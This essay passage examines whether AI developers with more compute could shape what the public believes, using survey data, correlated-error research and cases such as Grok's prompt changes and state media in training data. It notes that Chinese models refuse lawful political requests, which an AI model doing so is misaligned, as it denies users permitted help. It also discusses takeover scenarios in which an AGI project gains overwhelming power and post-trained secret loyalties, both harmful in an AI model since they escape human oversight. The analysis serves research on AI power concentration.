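The formula assumes that the leader and the follower improve at the same rate. Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR, an independent group that assesses AI risk, argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* that this may stop being true. She accepts that the leading companies have stayed within a few months of one another. But if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a gap of a few months becomes a much larger gap in capability.

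When effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a company three months ahead of a rival has about twice as much of it. If progress became ten times faster, the same lead would give the company about 870 times as much. Cotra thinks there is a good chance that a company slightly ahead at that point would soon have AI vastly more powerful than anyone else's. Police and armies might then have to rely on that company's models to defend themselves against those same models.

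Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) extends the idea to a scenario in which the first project to build AGI uses it to develop far more capable systems, gains an overwhelming advantage, and becomes a world government in practice without anyone having planned it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) The research group presents this as unfinished work and says progress would have to be very fast, continue for a long time, and depend little on anyone outside the project. It thinks a private company is the least likely kind of project to end up in this position, because the company's own government could see what was happening and take control. Rival countries could also threaten war or withhold parts needed to make chips.

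If something like this happened, chatbots' answers to the public would be a small part of the problem. But even a weaker version would matter here, because it could lengthen the lag from months to years.

There is fairly good evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, and 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the results. METR's best guess is that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on tasks that are easy to measure, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes about 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI, but Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that estimate from the public version, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet"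 its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic already has.

OpenAI's results are more mixed. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its agents completed alone rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that serve OpenAI's models. OpenAI says humans remain central to the work.

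Research that AI has sped up may not keep accelerating. Better models help find better methods, which produce better models, but each new method may also be harder to find than the last. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that progress would keep accelerating at a company that stopped adding researchers and training compute if one extra point on Epoch's index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Their rough figure for the actual gain, published in September before METR's report, is 9 per cent. They say the gain has been rising, so the gap may have narrowed since then.

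Cunningham and colleagues also list things that could slow the loop, several of which depend on hardware. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and AI systems that do research also need chips to run. A company with ten times the compute could run many more of these systems, so chips would matter more than they do when people do most of the research.

Whether the leader then pulls away depends on who else gets the tools. In the earlier example, the leader had a tenfold advantage in effective compute and the follower was 10 months behind. If only the leader starts to progress twice as fast, the lag grows to about 22 months after one year. If the follower speeds up equally, the advantage stays tenfold and the lag falls to five months. Cotra's proposal to require companies to sell any model they use internally would push towards the shorter lag.

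The measured lags have not changed suddenly so far. But METR's evidence included three internal Anthropic models better than any the public had seen, and a comparison of released models would miss such a lead.

### The best model and a good enough one

Even a large lead in the best model may not give an advantage in every use. Fogelson and colleagues compare a developer whose spending on compute keeps growing exponentially with one whose spending stays fixed, where both benefit from better chips and methods. They prove that the gap eventually vanishes on any measure with a ceiling, such as a score out of 100, because the leader runs out of room to improve and the follower catches up. The gap never closes on many measures without a ceiling, such as the length of the longest task a model can complete.

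The strongest chess engines may go on improving for a very long time, but a cheap phone can already beat the world champion. A person who only wants to beat human opponents has no use for a better engine.

For much everyday information, accuracy has a ceiling. Once a model states a tax rule correctly, a stronger model can't state it more correctly. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, compared using frontier AI for everyday work to "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods." He said cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. The ceiling is harder to locate for a question such as whether a government could have avoided a war, because a better model might always find another document or a stronger argument.

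Fogelson and colleagues say that models' persuasiveness could level off or keep rising with compute. If it levels off, many developers will eventually have models about as persuasive as the leader's, and the leader's extra chips will add little to its influence. If it keeps rising, the richest owners will keep their advantage. A small edge could also matter when two models argue for opposite sides, because the slightly better one might win most of the time.

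A good enough model still needs chips to answer people. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run models is growing three- to fourfold a year while demand grows about tenfold. A follower with an excellent model and few chips could serve only a small audience from its own data centres. Some people can run a model at home instead. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. Anyone who accepts performance up to a year behind the frontier can therefore do without a hyperscaler, although most people will probably find it easier to open an app.

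## How many people rely on a few models, and what shared reliance does

The third step of the argument is that many people rely on AI models for information and advice. Surveys can count how many people ask models questions, but it is harder to measure how many accept the answers without checking another source. Such unchecked acceptance would give a model epistemic authority.

### How many people ask

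*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February, found that 49 per cent use chatbots and 24 per cent use one every day. The Reuters Institute, which studies journalism at Oxford University, surveyed 18,921 people in nine countries for its *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026). Half had deliberately used generative AI in the previous week, according to ECO's *Só 8% das pessoas usam IA para notícias* (2026). In the six countries with earlier figures, weekly use rose from 18 per cent in 2024 to 34 in 2025 and 51 in 2026.

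Company totals are harder to check. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. ChatGPT is well ahead of its rivals in both surveys:

| Assistant | Reuters Institute: used in the past week (per cent) | Pew: American adults who ever use it (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 34 | 44 |
| Gemini | 24 | 24 |
| Copilot | 11 | 17 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |

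Pew also found that 14 per cent of Americans use Meta AI, 8 per cent use Grok and 3 per cent use Character.ai. Roughly nine in ten American chatbot users use ChatGPT. But the American figures for the seven chatbots add up to 116 per cent, more than twice the share who use any chatbot, so the average user has tried two or three. Most people who depend on ChatGPT seem to know of at least one other chatbot they could ask.

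### News and other questions

Far fewer people ask chatbots for news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), part of its annual Digital News Report, reports that 10 per cent of people do so each week, up from 7 per cent a year earlier, and only 1 per cent call chatbots their main source. Press Gazette's *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (2026) cites a higher figure of 21 per cent from the British regulator Ofcom, but this counts use over a month. In Ofcom's survey, 77 per cent had got news from the BBC.

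These figures depend heavily on the wording of the question. Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* found that 25 per cent of Americans got at least some news from chatbots in August 2025, when the possible answers were "often", "sometimes", "rarely" and "never". Six months later Pew asked a yes-or-no question, and 13 per cent said yes. The drop probably reflects the new wording rather than a fall in use, since chatbots were spreading everywhere else. People who rarely do something probably tend to say no when the only other answer is yes.

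In the Reuters Institute's autumn survey, 12 per cent of Americans had used AI for news in the past week, which is comparable to the online reach of CNN or the New York Times. But when a story breaks, only 1 per cent of Americans turn first to a chatbot, compared with 36 per cent who turn to a news organisation they prefer and 28 per cent who turn to a search engine, according to a Pew poll reported in Mediaite's *Overhyped?*.

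News is only a small part of what people believe about the world, which also includes answers to questions such as whether a medicine is safe or why a war began. Weekly use of AI to get information of any kind rose from 11 per cent in 2024 to 38 per cent in 2026, according to *El uso de la IA para acceder a las noticias está creciendo* (Santamato, 2026). In a given week, 24 per cent of people research a topic with AI and 20 per cent ask it for advice. The share asking it factual questions was 11 per cent in 2025, according to the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*. Pew found that 20 per cent of American adults use chatbots for medical advice. The evidence that many people rely on AI is much stronger for general information than for news.

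### Trust and checking

According to the Reuters Institute, 20 per cent of people trust news from chatbots, compared with 37 per cent who trust most news most of the time. Trust in chatbot news is 44 per cent among chatbot users and 17 per cent among everyone else. Among people who use AI specifically for news, 72 per cent told the institute in the autumn that they trust the answers. Trust may lead people to use chatbots, or using them may build trust, and a single survey can't separate the two. In either case, distrust among non-users does not protect the people who use chatbots.

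People can also rely on a source they don't fully trust. Felix Simon, one of the institute's researchers, thinks people turn to AI more for convenience than out of trust, according to the Turkish news report *Türkiye'de haber için yapay zeka sohbet robotu kullananların oranı yüzde 14'e çıktı* (2026). Someone who wouldn't vouch for an answer may still act on it because checking it takes time.

Many people say they check the sources of AI answers. Across 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked, 9 per cent of people use chatbots for news, and 4 per cent, or a little under half of those users, say they always or often click through to the original source. In the 2025 survey, a third of people who saw AI answers in search results said they always or often clicked through, and 28 per cent said they rarely or never did. Many said they took more care over health and politics.

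Pew tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked a link inside Google's AI summary on only 1 per cent of visits to search pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8 per cent of those visits, compared with 15 per cent when there was no summary. Clicks are an imperfect measure of checking, since simple facts don't need a second source, but the gap between these figures and the survey answers is large enough to suggest that people overstate how often they check.

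A third of people who use chatbots for news ask them whether a news source is reliable. A slanted or mistaken model could affect both what these people read about an event and which newspapers they trust to correct what the model says.

For now, people who get news from chatbots tend to have many other sources. Among the heaviest news consumers, 18 per cent use chatbots for news, compared with 7 per cent of people who look at the news once a day. The risk would grow if chatbots became common among people who get little news elsewhere.

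### How a few companies gain most of the users

People can read an AI assistant's answers without choosing to use one. In the Reuters Institute's autumn survey, 57 per cent of people had come across AI in a search engine in the past week, and 25 per cent had on a phone, tablet or computer. Pew found that 60 per cent of American adults read AI summaries in search results, a larger share than use chatbots.

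Comparing France with other countries gives some idea of how much defaults matter. When the Reuters Institute ran its 2025 survey, Google had not yet introduced its AI summaries in France, and only 29 per cent of French respondents had seen an AI search answer in the past week, compared with 61 per cent in the United States, 64 per cent in Britain and 70 per cent in Argentina. Other differences between the countries may explain part of the gap. Defaults also seem to reach people who would not seek out a chatbot. Young people are much more likely than older people to use ChatGPT, but the institute found almost no age gap for Copilot and Meta AI, probably because both are built into products that people already use.

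A search engine used to return a list of documents and leave the reader to compare them. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a single fluent answer hides the disagreement among those documents and gives the reader "the feeling of knowing without the labor of judgment". Their argument is theoretical. Encyclopaedias have always done something similar, but readers did not depend on them to reach nearly everything else they might look up.

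Reliance on a few AI models could weaken the alternatives over time. Google searches sent 33 per cent fewer readers to a group of more than 2,500 news sites in a year, according to Nation Thailand's *Social media overtakes news websites as AI reshapes global media* (2026). The cause is not settled, but if AI answers are responsible, they are reducing the income of the sites that people would use to check a chatbot.

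Personal history can also keep people with one company. An assistant that has stored two years of conversations has a record of its user's job, illnesses and unfinished projects, and a rival would start without it. This gives people a reason not to switch, but it is hard to say how many stay because of it.

People may also encounter the same model under several names. Microsoft built Copilot largely on OpenAI's models. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple's next generation of models, including those behind Siri, would be based on Gemini. News sites are adding AI features too. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that 20 per cent of people had seen an AI-made bullet-point news summary in the past week. A newspaper is more likely to rent a model for this than to train one. Someone who asks a question of a phone assistant, a search engine and a newspaper's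 chatbot could get all three answers from one company's model.

### The same mistake many times over

Shared reliance can do harm even if no owner wants to influence anybody. Suppose a thousand pharmacists each misremember one dose in a hundred. They get different drugs wrong, so a colleague will often notice a mistake. Now suppose they all ask one model, which also gets one dose in a hundred wrong. The average error rate is the same, but every pharmacist is wrong about the same drugs, so no colleague can catch the mistakes.

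In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2021) use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. They model firms that hire from one pool of candidates, using either a shared algorithm or their own less accurate judgement. An individual firm does better with the algorithm, but when every firm uses it, the hires can be worse overall because no firm independently assesses the candidates it wrongly ranks low.

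In *Picking on the Same Person*, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2022) tested whether systems that share components reject the same people everywhere. Sharing training data reliably had this effect, but sharing an underlying model gave mixed results that depended on how developers adapted it. The training data result is relevant to chatbots because competing companies train on much of the same public text.

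Newer work measures correlated error, the same mistake made in many places because of a shared model or shared data. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a job applicant screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If they had picked at random among three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time.

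The questions probably explain some of that agreement, since a well-designed exam includes wrong answers that tempt people too. But mistakes were also more alike among models from the same company, and among larger, more accurate models even when they came from different companies.

Different models can give similar answers even when a question has no correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all of the 1,250 replies compared time to either a river or a weaver.

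### Whether models narrow what people think

*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews a large body of research and argues that models are making people's language, opinions and reasoning more alike. The evidence is strongest for language. Text from models varies less in style and vocabulary than text from people. College application essays written by models resemble those of affluent applicants and differ less from one another than essays written by people do. Writing on Reddit and in scientific papers has become more uniform as AI use has spread, but this correlation doesn't establish that AI caused the change.

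When researchers ask a model to answer as a member of a particular group, it tends to give the group's average view and omit the range of views around it. If 60 per cent of a town wants a bypass and the model always gives the majority view, its answers leave out the other 40 per cent.

The review's larger claim is that people absorb these patterns, write and think in them, and so reinforce them. This is mostly conjecture. A person can use a model's phrasing in an email without adopting the opinions in its output. Sourati and colleagues attribute the patterns partly to next-word prediction, which they say favours common phrases over rare ones. This is doubtful, because a model that had learned the probabilities perfectly, and chose words at random according to them, would use rare phrases as often as people do. Post-training is a more likely cause, and the review cites evidence that training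 on human ratings reduces variety. If post-training is the cause, developers could reverse some of the narrowing.

*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) describes how a model's answer might become a person's belief. It defines belief offloading as using an outside resource to form, maintain or revise a belief, and sets three conditions. The person must hold the belief at least partly because of what the AI produced, must reason or act on it, and must keep doing so after the conversation ends. Related beliefs may then change as well.

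In the paper's example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, and it suggests Waitrose, an expensive supermarket. The newcomer keeps shopping there, though a cheaper shop might have suited them better, and gradually comes to identify with a "posh" set of people. The example is invented and the paper is conceptual, so it doesn't estimate how often this happens.

A neighbour's recommendation could meet all three conditions too. Guingrich and colleagues reply that a chatbot composes and frames the belief, whereas a human witness passes on a belief they already hold. That distinction seems weak, because doctors and teachers also compose and frame beliefs. The number of people involved is a more convincing difference. Neighbours recommend different shops, while one model may send most newcomers to the same shop, and an update to the model could redirect them all in a week.

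### Whether several models are several sources

Suppose two models each get 10 questions in 100 wrong, and each question has three wrong answers. If their mistakes were independent, they would both be wrong on one question in 100 and give the same wrong answer on one in 300. When they agreed, they would be wrong only about 0.4 per cent of the time.

Now suppose that the second model fails on half of the questions that the first gets wrong. Kim and colleagues found that when two models are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. At that rate, they would share a wrong answer on 3 questions in 100, and an agreed answer would be wrong about 3.4 per cent of the time. Asking a second model still helps, since a single model is wrong 10 per cent of the time, but agreement is much weaker evidence than it looks. Disagreement is more informative, because it means that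 at least one of the models is wrong.

Several competing assistants give fairly good protection against one owner's slant, but much less against a mistake in the material they all learned from. Each company does its own post-training, so a slant that one owner adds on purpose won't normally appear in a rival's model unless the rival trained on the first model's answers. But competing companies train on much of the same text, so their models may repeat the same popular myth. To catch that kind of mistake, a person has to check something other than a chatbot, such as the original document.

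## How the views of an owner or a government get into a model's answers

The fourth step of the argument is that whoever controls a model can shape its answers. A chatbot's answer depends on the text it trained on, its post-training, the instructions it receives before each conversation, the documents it looks up and the rules about what it should refuse. The company that built the model can act at all of these points. Governments and publishers can act at some of them without owning a single chip. The costs and speeds in this table are rough:

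| Point of influence | Who can use it | Cost | Speed | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data: publishing text | Anyone who publishes a great deal, above all governments | A newsroom, no chips | Months or years, until a new model trains on the text | Very little, unless the data is public |
| Training data: filtering | The developer | Staff time and a training run | Months | Very little, unless the developer describes it |
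| Post-training | The developer, or anyone who alters an open-weight model | Much less than training from scratch | Weeks | Only the answers |
| System prompt | The developer, or a company that builds on the model | Almost nothing | Minutes | The wording if the company publishes it, otherwise the answers |
| Retrieved sources | The developer, search engines and publishers | Low | Hours or days | The citations, but not what the search passed over |
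| Refusals | The developer, sometimes under a government's rules | Low | Minutes for a filter, weeks for training | Open refusals, but evasive answers much less |

### Text that a government publishes

Governments that control their own press already influence chatbots they neither own nor regulate, according to *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, 2026). Developers train models on text from the open web, where governments publish a lot of material for free. Five of the paper's six studies are about China.

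The first study looked for traces of state media in training data. The researchers searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset, for long passages from about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and about 199,000 articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 per cent, 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3 to 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of the copied text.

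Outsiders can't search the training data of commercial models, so the second study tested what the models had memorised. The researchers took 20-word phrases typical of the state's articles and gave models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases correctly, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web.

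In the third study, the researchers changed the training data themselves. They took Llama 2 13b, an open-weight model that had been trained on little Chinese text, and trained copies of it further on scripted news, on other state-controlled news about the same topics, or on random Chinese web pages. Each copy then went through ordinary post-training in English. After 6,400 scripted articles, a copy's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no change. All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, but scripted news had the largest effect. When the researchers asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles the answer was that China is a democracy.

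This experiment is the strongest evidence that state media can slant a model's answers. The effect may be smaller in commercial models, because a few thousand articles added at the end of training could matter more than the same articles scattered through trillions of words.

In a study of a commercial model, nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions asked in Chinese and in English. The answers were translated so that the assistants couldn't tell which language each had come from. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75 per cent of the time, compared with about half the time for questions that weren't about China. The gap was wider in larger models, and it also appeared with questions that real users had asked.

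The last study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of their language. Where the press was less free, chatbots' answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the government than their answers in English. In the countries with the freest press, the answers in the national language were about as favourable as those in English, or slightly less so. This is a correlation, and people who write in a language may have other reasons to favour its government. But the pattern remained when the researchers compared the answers with those in Chinese or Spanish instead of English.

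Waight and colleagues accept that no single study is decisive, and they think the influence has so far been unintentional. Most of the models they describe are now old, but they have repeated three of the studies with newer models and put the results on a companion website.

A government with no data centre can affect a model's answers through what its press office publishes, even if a foreign company trained the model on its own chips. The argument about hardware doesn't cover this case, because its premise is that influence over answers comes from owning compute.

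### What remains on the open web

Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, measured how much text developers are likely to collect from state media. They searched FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two large public collections of web text for training models, and found 118 million state media articles in 114 languages. Their definition of state media includes both independent public broadcasters, such as the BBC, and outlets whose reporting a government controls, such as Russia's RT. The government-controlled outlets' share of English state media pages rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025.

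Most of that change comes from a fall in independent pages. State media of both kinds shrank from 0.36 to 0.19 per cent of all English pages over the same period. Multiplying these figures, controlled outlets grew only from about 0.14 to 0.18 per cent of the collection, while independent ones fell from 0.22 to about 0.01 per cent. Li and colleagues attribute the recent fall to publishers blocking the programs that collect web pages. Publishers have good reasons not to give AI companies their work for free, which don't apply to a government that wants to spread its views.

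The exact figures depend on labels from 2025, which count Voice of America as controlled because its parent agency had just lost its independent status. With labels from 2022, the share rises from 33 to 82 per cent.

State media make up a much larger part of the web in some smaller languages, including 17.8 per cent of Uyghur pages and 7.8 per cent of Belarusian ones. The figure for Chinese is only 0.2 per cent, far below the 1.64 per cent that Waight and colleagues found. But Li and colleagues counted only pages on the outlets' own websites, and most of the copies Waight and colleagues found were elsewhere. If only 12 per cent of the 1.64 per cent counts, the result is also about 0.2 per cent. (The two teams used different collections, so the match is partly luck.)

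A developer can also choose what to leave out of the training data. When the Latvian company Tilde trained a model for 34 European languages, it removed websites on lists of propaganda outlets (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026, *TildeOpen LLM*). It then sorted the remaining Russian text by topic and deleted groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues, about 5 per cent of the Russian documents. This probably removed some honest history along with the propaganda. Unlike publishing, filtering requires hardware, because the developer has to train a model on what is left. Tilde used 768 chips for about 1.5 million chip-hours.

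Some of the slant in training data may be unplanned. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training data of three open models and used other models to classify the documents by political leaning. Left-leaning documents were between 1.7 and 6.3 times as common as right-leaning ones. Across eight policy issues, the positions in the data correlated strongly with those in the models' answers, at 0.88 on average, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

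This suggests that an owner who wants a model with unusual politics has to counteract the text that nearly everyone trains on. It doesn't establish that the data caused the answers. The collections of web text correlated with one another at 0.96, so a model's answers would probably match another developer's data almost as well as its own.

### Changing the model after it has read the web

Post-training gives a developer a chance to put the views of an owner or a government into a model's answers. Ceron and colleagues found that one model's post-training data contained less political material than its pre-training web text, but that this material leaned further left. The model's positions already pointed the same way before post-training, which mostly made them stronger.

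A test by the Washington Post in June 2026 suggests how much difference developers' choices can make. The newspaper asked six models political questions and limited each answer to 30 words. A reporter then marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* gives the results:

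| Model | Left only (per cent) | Right only (per cent) | Both (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 80 | 3 | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 | 7 | 23 |
| Gab's Arya | 50 | 3 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43 | 0 | 57 |
| Grok 4.3 | 40 | 33 | 27 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 0 | 93 |

GPT-5.5 gave only a right-leaning position in one answer, which was 3 per cent of its total, so the test must have had only about 30 questions. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini is still too large to be due to chance. OpenAI and Google train on much of the same public text, so the difference probably comes from what they did after that training. Google says it designs Gemini to give balanced answers.

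Giving a model the owner's politics seems harder than making it balanced. Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built its model Arya on conservative principles, yet Arya's one-sided answers were nearly all left-leaning. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* suggests that Grok leans left more often than right because it trained on the same data as its rivals, or even on their answers. But on trans rights, Grok gave only the right-leaning position, which its owner, Elon Musk, also holds publicly. The Decoder takes this as a sign that someone intervened on that topic, which is plausible, though a match on one topic doesn't prove it.

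Post-training could also give a model a slant that is harder to detect, such as a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group. A short list of political questions would be unlikely to reveal such a loyalty.

### Grok and its owner

A system prompt consists of instructions that the operator places before every conversation. Changing it doesn't require retraining the model, so a company can alter millions of answers within minutes. The best-documented case of a private owner doing this involves Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI).

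In February 2025, Grok briefly censored sources after a change that shielded Musk from claims about misinformation. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI blamed an unauthorised change both then and three months later, when Grok began posting about a supposed genocide of white South Africans. Someone had changed Grok's prompt on 14 May at about 3.15 a.m. in California. In a statement that IT-Online reprinted, xAI said this change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and broke its rules.

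xAI didn't say who had made the change, only that the person had got around its review process, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025). It promised stricter reviews, a team to monitor answers around the clock and publication of its prompts. If xAI's account is true, one employee could put words into a chatbot's answers without the owner's knowledge, so formal ownership may not be the same as control.

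xAI made the next changes deliberately. In June, a user complained that Grok had said right-wing violence in the United States tended to be deadlier, a claim that several studies support. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. By 6 July, Grok's prompt included an instruction to be "politically incorrect". When the New York Times tested that version, Grok answered that the left had been linked to more violent incidents since 2016. Within days Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and withdrew the instruction, then restored it on 15 July, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*.

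In another case, a user asked Grok for the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and its answer was misinformation and disinformation. Musk said he would "fix that by morning". Afterwards, Grok's answer to the same question was low fertility rates, one of Musk's concerns (WUSF, 2025).

The New York Times also measured the overall shift by putting 41 political questions to Grok under the prompts that xAI had used at different times. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, mainly on government and the economy, but about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion (reported in FlowingData, *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences*, 2025). A business version of Grok without these prompts gave much more neutral answers, so the prompts probably explain most of the difference, including the leftward shift, which Musk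 presumably didn't want.

Grok has repeatedly contradicted its owner, Elon Musk. In early 2025, The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* said Grok 3 would criticise Musk but doubted that this would last. By March 2026, xAI was calling Grok 4.20 the only "non-woke" AI, according to Fox News' *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*. Three months later, the Washington Post tested its successor and found that it still presented only the left-leaning side of an issue more often than only the right-leaning side. Musk could get an answer changed by the morning after he noticed it, but after a year of changes the model still did not generally agree with him.

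### What the model looks up

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer and add the documents they find to the model's input. The search can slant an answer even if the model itself has no slant.

In October 2026 the research studio Convovo asked two models to name one candidate to vote for in each of nearly 500 American elections. Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in 92 per cent of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97 per cent. Convovo's head, Tapan Parikh, then switched off web search for a sample of 30 races. Grok made no choice in 27 of them and chose Democrats in the other three, according to UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats*. GPT still chose Democrats in 24 of the 30. Parikh concluded that GPT's leaning came mainly from the model itself and Grok's mainly from its searches and sources.

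IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* describes those searches. Grok searched more often for candidates' views on immigration, taxes and crime, and it cited a Christian conservative voter guide in 39 per cent of its answers. GPT searched more often for health care and abortion, and sometimes searched for the Democrat but not the Republican. It relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit, and OpenAI has commercial deals with the last three. A reader who checked every citation might find them all accurate and still not know what the system hadn't searched for.

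Neither company's ordinary app would recommend a candidate when Convovo asked directly. OpenAI objected that the study therefore didn't reflect how people use ChatGPT. This is a fair criticism of the percentages, but the same way of searching could affect a conversation about which issues matter in an election.

Publishers can also influence a model's answers through the articles it retrieves. Li and colleagues asked four older models about 251 disputed territories and let them retrieve articles from state media. In half of the 16 set-ups, this made the answers agree less often with Wikipedia, the researchers' standard of fact. When a model could read only state media from the country whose language the question used, its answers moved towards that country's claims. The effect was strongest with articles in English, which governments write for foreigners.

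Pooling the rival countries' media made answers more consistent across languages but produced the lowest agreement with Wikipedia. The pool may also be unbalanced. For a case study of Russia and Ukraine, Li and colleagues collected about 216,000 English articles from Russian state-controlled outlets and only 4,000 from Ukrainian ones. Ordinary searches also return articles from private newspapers, which reduce the share from both groups of outlets.

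### Refusals and China's rules

Government rules can also determine which requests a model refuses. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require providers to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. These categories are broad, and each company has to turn them into specific limits on its own model.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested those limits with requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. They wrote three versions of each request, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, and changed only the city names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models refused 86 per cent of the requests set in China, 24 per cent of those set abroad and 29 per cent of those set in an invented place. Kimi, for example, gave detailed help with a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese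 cities it directed the user to official channels instead.

The models were especially likely to refuse requests to organise people. They refused 24 per cent of requests to express support for the government, but 54 per cent of requests to mobilise others in support of it. For requests against the government, the figures were 42 and 66 per cent. Earlier researchers found a similar pattern in Chinese internet censorship, which often tolerated criticism but removed posts that could bring people together.

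The models' refusals went further than that older pattern, because they also covered a good deal of criticism that involved no organising. In a separate test, three of the four models correctly recognised 95 per cent of the time that such criticism didn't threaten public order by mobilising people. So an inability to tell the difference doesn't explain the refusals. A company that could be punished for allowing too much, but not for blocking too much, may choose to block more. This also harms the government, which can learn about corruption and failed policies from public criticism.

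When the researchers asked in Chinese, the models were more likely to avoid the question than to refuse it openly, so counting only open refusals would miss these evasions. About 23 per cent of the Chinese answers gave vague help or referred the user to official channels, compared with 2 per cent in English.

Liu and colleagues don't claim that Chinese law caused the pattern, because training data or general caution could contribute. American models also refused more requests about China, 23 per cent compared with almost none about other places. When the researchers compared political requests with other harmful ones, they found no statistically significant sign that Chinese models were stricter about politics in particular. There is much stronger evidence that models respond differently when the word "China" appears in a request.

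### The American order on "woke AI"

The United States government has tried to use its purchasing to influence models' answers. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order on "woke AI" that requires the language models federal agencies buy to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". In December the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to put the requirement into their contracts.

The order is much weaker than China's rules because it leaves companies free to sell the public any model they like. But a developer that wants government business might find it easier to change its model for everyone than to maintain two versions. An official also has to decide what counts as neutral, and could apply the word more strictly to models that contradict the president. So far the order has had little visible effect on chatbots offered to the public. The Decoder concluded from the Washington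 Post's test that the campaign against "woke" AI had not changed their political leaning.

### Where the fourth step breaks

Users can notice a crude slant quickly. By 8 July 2025, within days of the new prompt, users were complaining about Grok's move to the right (Fortune, 2025). But people don't necessarily leave when they notice a slant, and some of Grok's users on X probably wanted one.

Outside testing takes few resources. The New York Times needed only 41 questions and a set of old prompts. Companies' own tests are less useful for this purpose, because a company can choose a flattering measure. OpenAI told Fox News that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's responses show detectable political bias, while the Washington Post found one-sided answers from OpenAI's model more than 80 per cent of the time. Both figures could be correct, since most real conversations have nothing to do with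 politics.

Published prompts help outsiders only if they are complete. In Convovo's tests, every request to Grok carried about 1,240 extra tokens that the researchers could not see or remove. Leaks could reveal hidden changes, and they are more likely when a model is retrained, which takes a team, than when a prompt is rewritten, which one employee can do.

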